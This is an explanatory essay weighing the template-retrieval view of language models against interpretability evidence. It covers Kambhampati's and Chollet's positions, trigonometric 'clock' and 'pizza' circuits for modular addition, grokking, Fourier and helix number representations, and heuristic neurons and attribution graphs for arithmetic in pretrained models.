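# Learned algorithms and internal world models as evidence against the template-retrieval view of language models

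## What the retrieval view claims, and how a network can be inspected

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. These models solve equations, write working programs and draw up long plans, and researchers disagree about how they do it. The retrieval view holds that a model's apparent reasoning consists of recovering or adapting material it absorbed in training. Its opponents hold that a network sometimes acquires a learned algorithm in training, a procedure that nobody programmed by hand and that gives correct answers on inputs the network never trained on. Some opponents also hold that networks form world models, internal states that track the situation behind the text and that the network uses to produce its output.

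For years, people mostly argued about the retrieval view from models' answers alone. Mechanistic interpretability adds evidence from inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the study of a network's internal mechanisms in relation to its behaviour.

### The view in its proponents' words

Subbarao Kambhampati, a computer scientist at Arizona State University who works on automated planning, gave the view its best-known name. Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, calls language models "n-gram models on steroids". An n-gram model predicts the next word from the n − 1 words before it, by counting which words followed them in a body of text. He describes the model behind the original ChatGPT as roughly a 3001-gram model. Almost no passage of 3,000 words occurs twice, so a plain table of counts would be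 useless at that length, and the model must be doing something looser than lookup. He calls this "universal approximate retrieval". A database returns a stored record exactly, whereas a language model reconstructs a completion word by word, with probabilities, so on his account even memorizing a complete answer is not guaranteed.

He and his group support this with an experiment. They gave GPT-4 problems from Blocksworld, a toy domain where a planner restacks blocks into a target arrangement, and then disguised the names of the actions and objects. The disguise makes no difference to a conventional planning program. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, report that GPT-4, with no worked example in the prompt, solved 210 of 600 problems with the ordinary names and 1 of 600 with deceptive ones. They took this as a sign that the model was approximately retrieving plans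 rather than making them.

Kambhampati and colleagues also argue from speed. A language model spends constant time on each token, but some questions, such as whether a theorem follows from a set of axioms, can require an unlimited amount of work, so a model that answers such a question in one token cannot be working it out. This seems right, but it doesn't apply to an equation like 3x + 5 = 26, which needs one subtraction and one division. The argument is also weaker for a model that writes out intermediate steps and so spends more tokens on harder problems, although Kambhampati and colleagues reply in a footnote that this changes the original prompt or training.

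François Chollet, who created the Keras software library, also built ARC, an intelligence test made up of grid puzzles meant to resist memorization. In a 2024 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, he called language models a "big interpolative memory". He thought they solved a school mathematics problem by finding the right template in memory, putting in the new values, and running it to get the solution. He didn't mind people calling this reasoning, but he denied that models could put together a new program on the spot when no stored one fitted. Elsewhere that year, he gave the example of the equation ax + b = c. Most people solve it by a method they learned at school, and Chollet counted this as memorization too, of templates instead of single answers.

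On several benchmarks, models have since passed the limits on ability that Kambhampati and Chollet stated in 2024. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) reports that the model scored 62.7% on unfamiliar interactive puzzles under standard conditions. *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp, 2025) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 of 360 new planning tasks, against 234 for the best conventional planner. Whether models work by retrieval is a separate question, and Kambhampati still thinks they do. In Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), he applies the term approximate retrieval even to models that write long chains of reasoning before they answer, and says that most of the time they "probably are not learning the algorithm". Chollet has moved further from this view, writing in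 a January 2025 note, which the programmer Simon Willison reproduces on his weblog, that a system able to pass the first ARC test shows something that "isn't pure memorized skill".

### Three versions, and what each predicts

Kambhampati's reconstructed completions differ from Chollet's templates, and other people who repeat the view often mean something cruder than either. Three versions of the view differ in what they predict about how a model performs on held-out inputs (inputs absent from its training data), what a researcher would find inside the network, and which training documents an answer depends on.

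The strongest version of the retrieval view is answer retrieval, which holds that the model reproduces stored answers or fragments of text. On this view, it solves 3x + 5 = 26 because that equation appeared near "x = 7" in its training data. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block imagined the limiting case, a machine that imitates intelligence with a giant table of inputs and outputs. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, point out that the sceptical view treats language models as rough real-world versions of this machine. Such a model should fail on an equation that nobody has ever printed, and 37x + 411 = 2298 is probably one. Chollet's textbook, *Deep Learning with Python*, describes a similar failure on a riddle that gives the number of Alice's brothers and sisters and asks how many sisters her brother has. Models generally got it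 right with the numbers common online (three brothers, two sisters) but quickly went wrong with others. Answer retrieval also predicts that the network links whole problems directly to their answers. When it solves 3x + 5 = 26, there should be no trace of 21, the value of 26 − 5 that a person would write down as an intermediate step. Each answer should also depend on a few documents, so a model trained without them should be unable to produce it.

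A weaker claim is that the model interpolates between examples, blending stored ones according to their similarity to the input. Suppose a model has stored 3x + 5 = 23, where x is 6, and 3x + 5 = 29, where x is 8. Averaging the two answers gives 7 for 3x + 5 = 26, which is correct because x = (c − b)/a changes linearly with c. But if the stored examples are 2x + 5 = 17, where x is 6, and 4x + 5 = 17, where x is 3, averaging gives 4.5 for 3x + 5 = 17. The correct answer is 4, because x doesn't change linearly with a. If the model interpolates, its answers should be good where training examples are dense, and its errors should tend to grow as the numbers move away from those examples. Inside the network, a researcher should find activity that reflects closeness to stored cases, and a smooth blend of their answers instead of separate steps. The training documents that influence the answer most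 should be those with similar numbers.

Template retrieval is the weakest version and the hardest to refute. On this view, the model fetches a memorized procedure (subtract b from both sides, divide by a) and fills in the new values. It should then handle any a, b and c, apart from arithmetic errors, and fail when a problem's form matches no stored procedure or resembles the wrong one. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* illustrates the second kind of failure. In May 2026, both models scored under 1% on the puzzles that GPT-6 Astra later did much better on, and one of their three common failures was mistaking a new environment for some other game. If template retrieval is right, the network should contain something that recognizes the type of problem, some way of holding the values of a, b and c, and a sequence of steps that does pass through 21. The training documents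 that matter should be those that demonstrate the method, with whatever numbers, and they should matter about equally for every equation of the type.

But a learned algorithm for linear equations would look much the same on all three points. In *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) estimated which training documents influence a model's answers. Their tasks for a model with 35 billion parameters included linear equations, limited to those with positive solutions so that the model would be right at least 80% of the time. They distinguished two patterns of influence. Under retrieval, a limited set of documents contributes heavily to an answer and most others hardly at all. Under generalisable reasoning, many loosely related documents each contribute a little, and contribute similarly to many different questions. This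 distinction works well for testing whether a model retrieves answers, but it can't separate template retrieval from a learned algorithm, because template retrieval would also be expected to produce the second pattern.

Two findings could count against the retrieval view. A network might solve a problem by a method that its training data never showed, in which case it is hard to say what it retrieved. Or it might build a procedure for a kind of problem it has no stored procedure for, which Chollet said language models cannot do.

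A model's answers alone rarely settle which version of the retrieval view is true. When Corrêa and colleagues replaced every name in their planning tasks with random strings, Gemini 3.1 Pro still solved 231 of the 360. Its written reasoning showed that in four of the eight domains it had often recognised a familiar puzzle, such as the box-pushing game Sokoban, from the structure alone. In the other four it never did, yet it solved only 4, 1, 1 and 1 fewer tasks than with the original names. Because the researchers had generated new tasks, this is strong evidence against answer retrieval. It is little evidence for or against template retrieval, because a general planning method learned in training would work just as well on the renamed tasks.

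### What there is to look at inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design from 2017, and their basic training task is to predict the next token. Given a stretch of text, the network assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. If the token that came next had probability p, the penalty is −log p, which is small when p is near 1 and large when p is near 0. Training then slightly adjusts each of the network's weights, the numbers that determine what it computes, in the direction that would have made the penalty smaller, and repeats this across an enormous body of text.

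Kambhampati holds that nothing in this procedure suggests that a model does principled reasoning. Beckmann and Queloz answer that we can infer little from the training objective about how a network meets it, and they are right on this narrow point. If a document reads "3x + 5 = 26, so x =", a network can get a low penalty either by recalling a stored copy of the line or by doing the algebra.

A transformer first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that typically runs into the thousands. From there on, each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. In the most common arrangement a layer makes two additions:

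h ← h + (output of the attention heads)

h ← h + (output of the MLP layer)

Here h is the residual stream at one position. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a score for each possible next token.

An attention head moves information from one token position to another. It assigns a weight to each position it can attend to, takes a weighted sum of the information at those positions, and adds the result to the residual stream at the current position. In the equation, heads at the final position might collect the 26 and the 5. An MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer works on one position at a time. It passes the vector there through many neurons, simple units that each respond to some pattern in the vector, and adds their outputs to the stream. If the network does subtract, an MLP layer could compute 21 from 26 and 5. Experiments are needed to determine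 whether real models do anything like this.

A network's activations are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A feature is a direction in the space of activations that stands for one recognisable property. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) gives parts of speech, named entities and relations of meaning as examples. Beckmann and Queloz describe a feature that Templeton and colleagues found in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, which responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures. When Templeton and colleagues forced the feature to ten times its normal maximum and asked the model about its own physical form, the model's reply was that it was the bridge.

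A circuit is a set of components and connections that together carry out an identifiable step. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) uses the term for small sets of neurons and attention heads that jointly implement one function. *A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) describes the whole model as a graph of causes and effects, and a circuit as the part of that graph responsible for the task.

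### Probes, ablation and activation patching

A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to read a quantity from a network's activations. To look for the intermediate value in ax + b = c, they would run a few thousand equations through the model, record the residual stream at some layer, and fit a linear function that predicts c − b from it. If the function also works on equations left out of the fitting, the activations contain that information. A probe alone can't show more than this, and the network may not use the information at all. Barez and colleagues warn that researchers have to consider carefully what they can conclude from its mere presence.

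Ablation disables a component, for instance by setting its output to zero or to its average over many inputs, and can show that the network needs that component for a task. If the model could no longer solve any linear equation after losing an attention head, whatever the numbers, that head would look like part of a general method. Answer retrieval would seem more plausible if disabling some neurons made the model fail on 3x + 5 = 26 but still solve 3x + 5 = 29.

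Activation patching tests whether an activation causes the output by replacing it with one from another input. It can also show what the activation carries, if the experimenter picks the two inputs well. For example, suppose a model outputs 7 for 3x + 5 = 26. The experimenter runs it on 2x + 8 = 32, where the answer is 12, and copies one activation from that run into the same place in the original run. If the activation holds the finished answer, the model should output 12. If it holds only the 32 from the right-hand side, the original run will subtract its own 5 and divide by its own 3, giving 9. If it holds the difference 32 − 8 = 24, the model should output 8, which solves neither equation and comes out only if the network subtracts first and then divides.

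## How small transformers learn modular addition

The learned algorithm that researchers understand best does modular addition, the kind of addition people do with clocks. The sum a + b mod p is the remainder when a + b is divided by p. On a twelve-hour clock, 10 + 3 is 1 because 13 divided by 12 leaves a remainder of 1. The task is a good test of the retrieval view because the table of sums is finite. A small network could memorize the whole table, and researchers can withhold part of it from training and know exactly which sums the network has never seen.

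### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition mod 113. Its input is three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and at the equals sign it gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. It trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible pairs. The network is tiny by the standards of language models, with a residual stream of 128 numbers, four attention heads and 512 neurons in its single MLP layer. Its tokens are arbitrary labels, so the network has to learn from the sums that 6 comes after 5.

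After long training it got nearly 100% of the held-out pairs right. When Nanda and colleagues took its weights apart, they found that it adds numbers by adding angles. The embedding, which turns each token into a vector, represents a number a by cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number that they call the frequency. This puts the p numbers at equal distances around a circle. The attention heads and the MLP layer then multiply these values together and combine the products as in two identities from school trigonometry:

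cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

The results give the position of the sum on the circle. A full turn leads back to the same point, so the network gets the remainder without ever dividing. Finally it scores each candidate answer c by how closely its position matches:

cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

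Take 5 + 4 mod 7, with k = 1. Each step around the circle is a seventh of a turn, about 51 degrees. The cosine and sine are −0.22 and −0.97 for 5, and −0.90 and −0.43 for 4. The first identity gives 0.20 − 0.42 = −0.22 and the second gives 0.97, which are the cosine and sine for 2. The candidates then score as follows:

| Candidate c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
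| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

The correct answer, 2, has the highest score by a wide margin. But with p = 113 and k = 1, the points on the circle are so close together that the neighbours of the correct answer score 0.998, and a slight error anywhere in the network could change the result. The network avoids this problem by using several circles at once. Nanda and colleagues found that their main model used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If it added the five scores with equal weight, the correct answer would score 5, because all five cosines equal 1 there, and its neighbours would score about −2. A wrong answer can score high at some of the frequencies but not at all of them, and the best one would score about 2.6.

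### Evidence from the weights and from ablation

Nanda and colleagues first noticed regular waves in the network's weights. A Fourier transform splits a list of numbers into waves of different frequencies, and a list of 113 numbers has 56 of them. An embedding that held unrelated facts about each number would probably spread over all 56. The network's embedding had appreciable strength at only six, and the later parts of the network used five of those.

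The same five frequencies appeared at the output. The weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores lay almost entirely along ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each frequency, with less than 0.55% left over. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to a single frequency. A weighted sum of five cosines of the form cos(w(a + b − c)) explained 95% of the variation in the network's scores over all pairs, including those it had never trained on.

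These findings show only that the network contains the components the algorithm needs. Nanda and colleagues used ablation to test whether the network depends on them. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores made the loss (the average penalty) considerably worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70%, so the other components had been adding a little noise. When they instead blocked the ten directions and let everything else through, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 expected from guessing evenly among the 113 answers. Together, these results are strong evidence that the proposed algorithm accounts for the network's success and that the rest of the network contributes nothing useful.

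### Grokking: from a memorized table to an algorithm

The network doesn't start out with this algorithm. It soon gets every training pair right, but its accuracy on held-out pairs stays low for thousands of epochs (passes through the training set). After around 10,000 epochs, held-out accuracy climbs to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues first reported this delayed jump in 2022 and called it grokking.

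Nanda and colleagues knew the final algorithm, so they could look for traces of it in earlier versions of the network. They measured restricted loss, which is the network's loss when it can use only the five key frequencies, and excluded loss, which is its loss on the training pairs with those frequencies removed. A memorized table should be spread over all the frequencies, so removing five should do little harm, but the trigonometric algorithm should fail without them.

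Up to about epoch 1,400, the excluded loss fell along with the ordinary training loss, so the network was memorizing. From then until epoch 9,400, the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The network was increasingly using the algorithm even for pairs it had already memorized, although its held-out results hardly changed. The held-out loss dropped suddenly only in the last phase, from epoch 9,400 to 14,000. Nanda and colleagues call this phase clean-up because the network was removing its memorized answers. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) summarizes the work and explains that, until then, noise from the memorized solution had obscured the general one.

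Weight decay, a common part of training that keeps shrinking every weight, pushes the network from the memorized table to the trigonometric algorithm. The algorithm needs smaller weights than the table, so weight decay favours it once both give the right answers. Without weight decay or a similar pressure, the networks never grokked. With enough training data, the delay vanished and accuracy on training and held-out pairs improved together.

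This history bears on the retrieval view because a single network moves from one kind of solution to the other. Early in training, answer retrieval describes the network well. By the end it doesn't, even for the training sums the network has seen thousands of times, because the network does badly on those sums when the key frequencies are removed.

He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, trace the frequencies a network learns, such as 14 and 35, to its random starting weights. They studied a simpler network without attention, mostly with p = 23. Every neuron starts with a faint mixture of all the frequencies, which grow at different speeds. The frequency that starts out strong, with its input and output waves well aligned, grows fastest and comes to dominate the neuron, a process they compare to a lottery.

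He and colleagues also explain how such crude neurons produce exact answers. Each neuron adds the correct cosine to the score, along with unwanted terms that depend on how its wave is shifted. When the shifts are spread evenly over many neurons, most of the unwanted terms cancel. In the idealised case that they solve exactly, false peaks remain at 2a and 2b mod p (3 and 1 in the example of 5 + 4 mod 7), but these are only about half as high as the peak at the correct answer.

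### The pizza algorithm

Other networks add differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) named the algorithm above the "clock" and compared two kinds of one-layer transformer on sums mod 59. One had ordinary attention. The other had fixed attention weights, so its heads could only add information from the two numbers together. The clock algorithm needs products such as cos(wa) cos(wb), which ordinary attention can supply because a weight that depends on one number multiplies information from the other.

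The network with fixed attention used what Zhong and colleagues call the pizza algorithm. It takes the average of the two points on the circle, which is the point halfway between them. All pairs with the same sum have their midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network can find the answer by checking which line the midpoint is on. The regions nearest to each line look like two opposite slices of a pizza. The score for a candidate c is

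|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The pizza method's score is the clock method's score multiplied by the distance from the centre to the midpoint between the two numbers on the circle, so the correct answer scores lower for some pairs than for others. In arithmetic mod 7 with k = 1, the sums 1 + 1, 5 + 4 and 6 + 3 all equal 2. The clock method gives the answer 2 a score of 1 each time, while the pizza method gives it 1, 0.90 and 0.22. If the modulus p is even, the pizza method can fail completely. On a twelve-hour clock, 1 and 7 are opposite each other and so are 2 and 8, so both midpoints fall on the centre and the method can't distinguish the two sums.

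Zhong and colleagues found this weakness in the trained network. When they reduced its embedding to a single circle, its accuracy fell to 32.8%, and it failed at particular values of a − b, as the formula predicts. With three circles, its accuracy was 91.4%. The pizza formula explained over 99% of the variation in the scores from each circle, compared with about 75% for the clock formula. They could also switch networks between the two algorithms by increasing or decreasing attention, and wider networks needed more attention before the clock algorithm became dominant.

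Nanda and colleagues had shown what goes into the MLP layer and what comes out, but not how its neurons do the work. Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, worked this out for pizza networks. The midpoint sits at half the angle of the sum, so the layer has to double that angle. Its neurons pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero (a function called ReLU). Each neuron responds to a wave with its own shift φ, and its output weights follow a wave with twice that shift. If there were infinitely many neurons, with every possible shift, their sum would be an integral with a simple value (here k includes the factor 2π/p):

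∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] · cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

A real network has a finite number of neurons, and each one in effect adds a thin rectangle to the area under the curve. In the main model, the total was within 3% to 5% of the exact integral. Yip and colleagues trained 151 networks from different random starts, and in 100 of them each neuron's input and output had the same main frequency, as this account requires. They also found that neurons carry a weaker wave at double their main frequency, which helps with exactly the pairs where the pizza algorithm is weak.

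In Zhong and colleagues' main experiments, only 34% of the one-layer networks that reached 100% held-out accuracy had embeddings that formed clean circles. For networks of two to four layers, the figure was between 6% and 12%. The remaining embeddings formed lines or more tangled curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that the variety is mostly superficial. They draw on the Chinese remainder theorem, which shows how to identify a number from its remainders. For example, 10 is the only number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13. The theorem can't break down a prime modulus such as 59 or 113, but they found that networks do something similar, though less exact. Each neuron is active for a group of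 answers that are close together on the circle for its frequency, and the correct answer is the one that falls in the active groups at every frequency. On this view, the clock and the pizza are two ways of doing this. They proved that the number of frequencies needed for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the modulus p, and the counts in trained networks followed the same pattern.

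McCracken and colleagues tested the same architectures as Zhong and colleagues and found that nearly all first-layer neurons still follow simple waves, so some networks with odd-looking embeddings may use the usual mechanism. But a description this broad fits many networks partly because it leaves out how they do the individual steps, and not all earlier claims of universality have held up. *A Toy Model of Universality* extended the trigonometric account to other mathematical groups, including the ways of reordering a list. McCracken and colleagues report that a later team trained networks on reordering under identical conditions and found a different circuit.

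### Multiplication in disguise

For a while, modular multiplication looked much messier than addition. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that models trained on addition used a few dominant frequencies, while models trained on multiplication used all frequencies, with a bias towards either cosines or sines.

Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that earlier researchers had put the numbers in the wrong order. When p is prime, the powers of a suitable number mod p run through all the values from 1 to p − 1. Mod 7, the powers of 3 starting from 3⁰ are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5. The exponent that produces a number is its discrete logarithm, so 6 has the logarithm 3 and 4 has the logarithm 4. These logarithms add up to 7, which is 1 mod 6, and 3¹ = 3 is the remainder when 6 × 4 = 24 is divided by 7. Multiplying nonzero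 numbers mod p is therefore equivalent to adding their logarithms mod p − 1.

Nguyen trained a transformer like the one Nanda and colleagues used, but on products mod 113, and sorted the numbers by their discrete logarithms. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons had a clear frequency, compared with none in the usual order, and the embedding had four main frequencies. The pattern appeared for ten primes and, at p = 113, from about 80% of random starts. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence that the network uses these frequencies is weaker than for addition. Still, an arbitrary reordering would be very unlikely to produce such a clean pattern.

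The result also shows that messy activations are not necessarily a sign of memorization, because this network looked disorganised until someone examined it in the right coordinates.

### What the held-out sums rule out

The network correctly answers thousands of sums that were never in its training data, so it can't simply be retrieving stored answers. It could still get some of these sums right by reworking stored examples. Since a + b = b + a, a network that had stored 5 + 4 could answer 4 + 5 by ignoring the order. A network trained by He and colleagues used this shortcut while it was still memorizing. It was right on the training pairs and their mirror images but failed on pairs that were new in both orders. In Nanda and colleagues' setup, about 30% of held-out pairs would have a mirror image in the training set, so the shortcut could explain about 30% accuracy on held-out pairs, but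 not the nearly 100% that the network reaches.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic*, Kim, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a diffusion model, which generates images from random noise. Given pictures of two letters that stood for numbers, the model had to draw the letter for their sum mod 23. The researchers withheld both orders of every test pair from training, so the model could not answer a + b by recalling b + a. Like the earlier models, it memorized first and generalized later, and its activations contained the products needed for the trigonometric identities.

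Interpolation between examples is harder to rule out from accuracy alone. If a network has stored 40 + 50 = 90 and 40 + 52 = 92, averaging gives 91 for 40 + 51, which is correct. Averaging fails only where the sums wrap around from 112 to 0. The evidence against interpolation comes from inside the network. At frequency 52, 40 and 41 are almost on opposite sides of the circle, so the network isn't blending neighbours on the number line. One formula with five frequencies also describes its scores for both trained and untrained pairs, leaving little to be explained by individual stored examples.

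The template-retrieval view can fit this result if it is modified. The training data contained only sums and their answers, with no worked method and no cosines, so the network can't have copied its procedure from a demonstration, which counts against the retrieval view. But after training, the network applies one fixed procedure to every input and never builds a new one. Chollet could call this procedure a template that training wrote into the weights. Whether "retrieval" still means much in that case depends partly on how far the procedure compresses the examples.

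The held-out pairs also come from the same 113 × 113 table as the training pairs, and the network has no token for 113 or any larger number, so nobody can test it on bigger numbers. It would have to be retrained for a new modulus, whereas a person who understands remainders only needs to be told the new one. The network trains on 30% of the possible pairs, while a language model sees a far smaller share of the possible sentences and has to learn many other things with the same weights. The small network has unusually good conditions for finding a compact rule, because it has only one small table to learn, makes tens of thousands of passes over it and is constantly pushed towards small weights.

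Most of the researchers acknowledge the limits of these results. Nanda and colleagues point out that larger models use more and larger circuits for much harder tasks, and that their own analysis took a great deal of manual work on one small network. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024), which observed grokking on sums of two to five numbers, says it remains difficult to explain fully how large language models do modular addition. Kim and colleagues leave open how far their mechanism extends beyond modular addition. These experiments establish that gradient training can produce a real algorithm from examples alone. Researchers have to study language models directly to learn whether it does so there, and they have found trigonometric features in language models doing ordinary arithmetic.

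## How language models do ordinary arithmetic

Representing numbers on a circle is less useful for ordinary addition than for addition mod 113, because ordinary sums don't wrap around, although their last digits do. For example, finding that 6 + 9 ends in 5 is addition mod 10. A language model that found the last digit this way would still need another way to find the size of the answer.

Pretrained models are also harder to test. There are only 10,000 addition problems with two whole numbers below 100, and nobody withheld any of them from the text these models trained on. A correct answer to 36 + 59 is therefore little evidence of how the model got it, so researchers have had to look at the model's activations.

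### Slow waves for size, fast waves for the last digit

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition* (2024), Zhou, Fu and colleagues studied GPT-2-XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters. After they fine-tuned it (trained it further) on sums of numbers up to 260, it got 99.7% of held-out sums right. For each of its 48 layers, they worked out what answer the model would give if it stopped there. Between layers 20 and 30 the answer was mostly wrong but often within 10 of the correct one.

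For 15 + 93, some components raised the scores of all numbers close to 108. Others raised the scores of every even number, or of every number ending in 8. The first group produced slow waves along the number line, and the second produced fast waves with periods of about 2, 2.5, 5 and 10. Adding the five strongest waves was enough to pick out 108.

Zhou and colleagues then filtered out the slow or the fast waves and measured the model's accuracy:

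| Waves removed | From attention only | From MLP layers only | From both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 99.1% | 35.9% | 5.9% |
| Fast | 78.4% | 98.1% | 27.1% |

The MLP layers contribute most to computing the answer's size, and attention contributes more to computing remainders. The model's errors fit this division. Without slow waves in the MLP layers, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but still had the right last digit. Without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6.

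The fast waves came from pretraining on general text. When Zhou and colleagues trained the same design from scratch on the same sums, it reached 94.4%, showed no fast waves and was often off by one. A smaller version, GPT-2-small, reached only 54% from scratch, but 100% when they gave it the pretrained model's number embeddings and started everything else from random values. So the pretrained embeddings contributed a way of representing numbers that the network could learn to add with. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) shows, however, that in models trained on addition from scratch, the waves depend on how the tokenizer splits numbers. If an answer takes several tokens, the model has to compute each one as a sum mod 1,000, and circles appear. If the answer is a single token, several strategies work, and the optimizer (the rule that adjusts the weights) affects which one the model learns.

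### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, looked at three models without fine-tuning them: GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama3.1-8B. On sums of two numbers below 100, their accuracies were 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0%. In all three, the residual stream at a number a roughly followed the formula

h(a) = C · B(a)

B(a) = [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100]

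B(a) lists nine values: the number a itself, and a cosine and a sine for each of four periods. The matrix C, which Kantamneni and Tegmark fitted to the activations, converts these nine values into the model's thousands of dimensions. As a increases, the first value grows linearly and each cosine and sine pair goes around a circle, so together they trace a generalized helix, like a spring that coils at four speeds.

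Researchers tested the formula with activation patching. They gave GPT-J a sum with the wrong first number, patched in the helix for the right one, and measured how much the right answer's score rose. At the best layer, the helix raised the score by 7.21, about 86% of the 8.34 rise produced by the model's real activation. Compressing the activations to nine dimensions with a standard statistical method recovered about 73% of the effect, and a polynomial recovered 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in shuffled order had no effect, so the formula is unlikely to succeed just because it is flexible.

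In GPT-J, a small set of attention heads copies the helices for a and b to the equals sign. MLP layers 14 to 18 turn them into a helix for a + b, and layers 19 to 27 turn that helix into scores for the answers. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses the clock algorithm. To add 36 and 59 on the circle with period 10, it adds 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn to get 1.5 turns, the position of numbers ending in 5. On the circle with period 100, it adds 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn to get 0.95, the position of 95.

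The experiments could not isolate the step that combines the two helices, so the use of trigonometric identities is only a hypothesis. This gap is considerable, because any method of finding the correct sum would produce a helix for a + b if the model stored the result the way it stores other numbers. The helix formula also did worse than the statistical compression on three of five other tasks, including the simple equation x − a = 0.

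### A bag of heuristics

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined individual neurons and reached a different conclusion. It studied addition, subtraction, multiplication and division in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and two Llama3 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters. Its main results are for the smaller Llama3 model on numbers up to 1,000, each of which is a single token for that model.

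To find the circuit that does arithmetic, Nikankin and colleagues copied the activations of one attention head or MLP layer at a time from one prompt into another, for example from 21 + 17 into 226 − 68, and looked for large shifts in the probabilities of the two answers. They found that a few attention heads copy the numbers and the operator to the last position, and MLP layers from the middle of the network onwards produce the answer. When they replaced everything outside this circuit with its average activation, the score of the correct answer kept 96% of its strength. Only about 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of those MLP layers were necessary for this result.

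Nikankin and colleagues plotted how strongly each neuron responded to every pair of numbers. One neuron in layer 24 responds to subtractions whose result is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of the numbers in that range. Others respond to remainders, to patterns of digits, or to two equal numbers. A few of these rules together can give the answer to 226 − 68, though none can alone. A rule for results from 150 to 180 and a rule for results ending in 8 leave 158, 168 and 178, and a second range, say 140 to 165, leaves only 158. They call this a "bag of heuristics", because the effects of the rules are added together in no particular order.

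A program compared the problems that most activated each neuron with the problems each rule covers, and counted a match when the overlap exceeded 60%. By this standard, 91% of the important neurons followed at least one rule. This high share depends on a loose standard, and the researchers acknowledge that choosing the rules by looking at plots introduced human bias.

The ablations are better evidence. Removing all the neurons for one rule lowered accuracy on problems the rule covered from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and lowered it less on other problems. The model still solved many of the covered problems because other rules also promoted the right answer. Nikankin and colleagues therefore also removed neurons from several of the rules that applied to a given problem. This lowered accuracy far more than removing the same number of neurons from rules that didn't apply. In Pythia,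 removing 25 neurons per layer from applicable rules brought accuracy close to zero. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* notes that ablating arithmetic neurons leaves many other abilities comparatively intact, so the loss of accuracy isn't just a result of general damage to the model.

On average, more neurons applied to problems the model got wrong than to problems it got right, so its mistakes did not come from a shortage of rules. On the problems it got wrong, the applicable neurons added slightly less to the correct answer's score.

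Nikankin and colleagues also tested checkpoints from earlier in Pythia's training and found nothing like grokking. The rules accumulated gradually, and ablating them already hurt performance at the earliest checkpoint they tested, after 23,000 of 143,000 training steps. They did not test earlier checkpoints because the model was not yet good at arithmetic, so an earlier period of plain memorization remains possible.

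### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic traced how the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku answers 36 + 59. They approximated its MLP layers with millions of features, which are usually easier to interpret than neurons, and drew an attribution graph, a diagram of which features affected which others on this prompt. The graph showed two main paths running in parallel.

The first path estimates the size of the answer. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into one for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and that feeds into one for a sum near 92. The second path finds the last digit. Features for a number ending in 6 and a number ending in 9 feed into one for that pair of endings, which feeds into one for a sum ending in 5.

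The two paths then combine to give 95, the number ending in 5 that is closest to 92. The size estimate already includes the contribution of the last digits, so in this account there is no step that carries a 1 from the ones column to the tens column. The estimate only has to be within 5 of the true sum, because numbers with the same last digit are at least ten apart.

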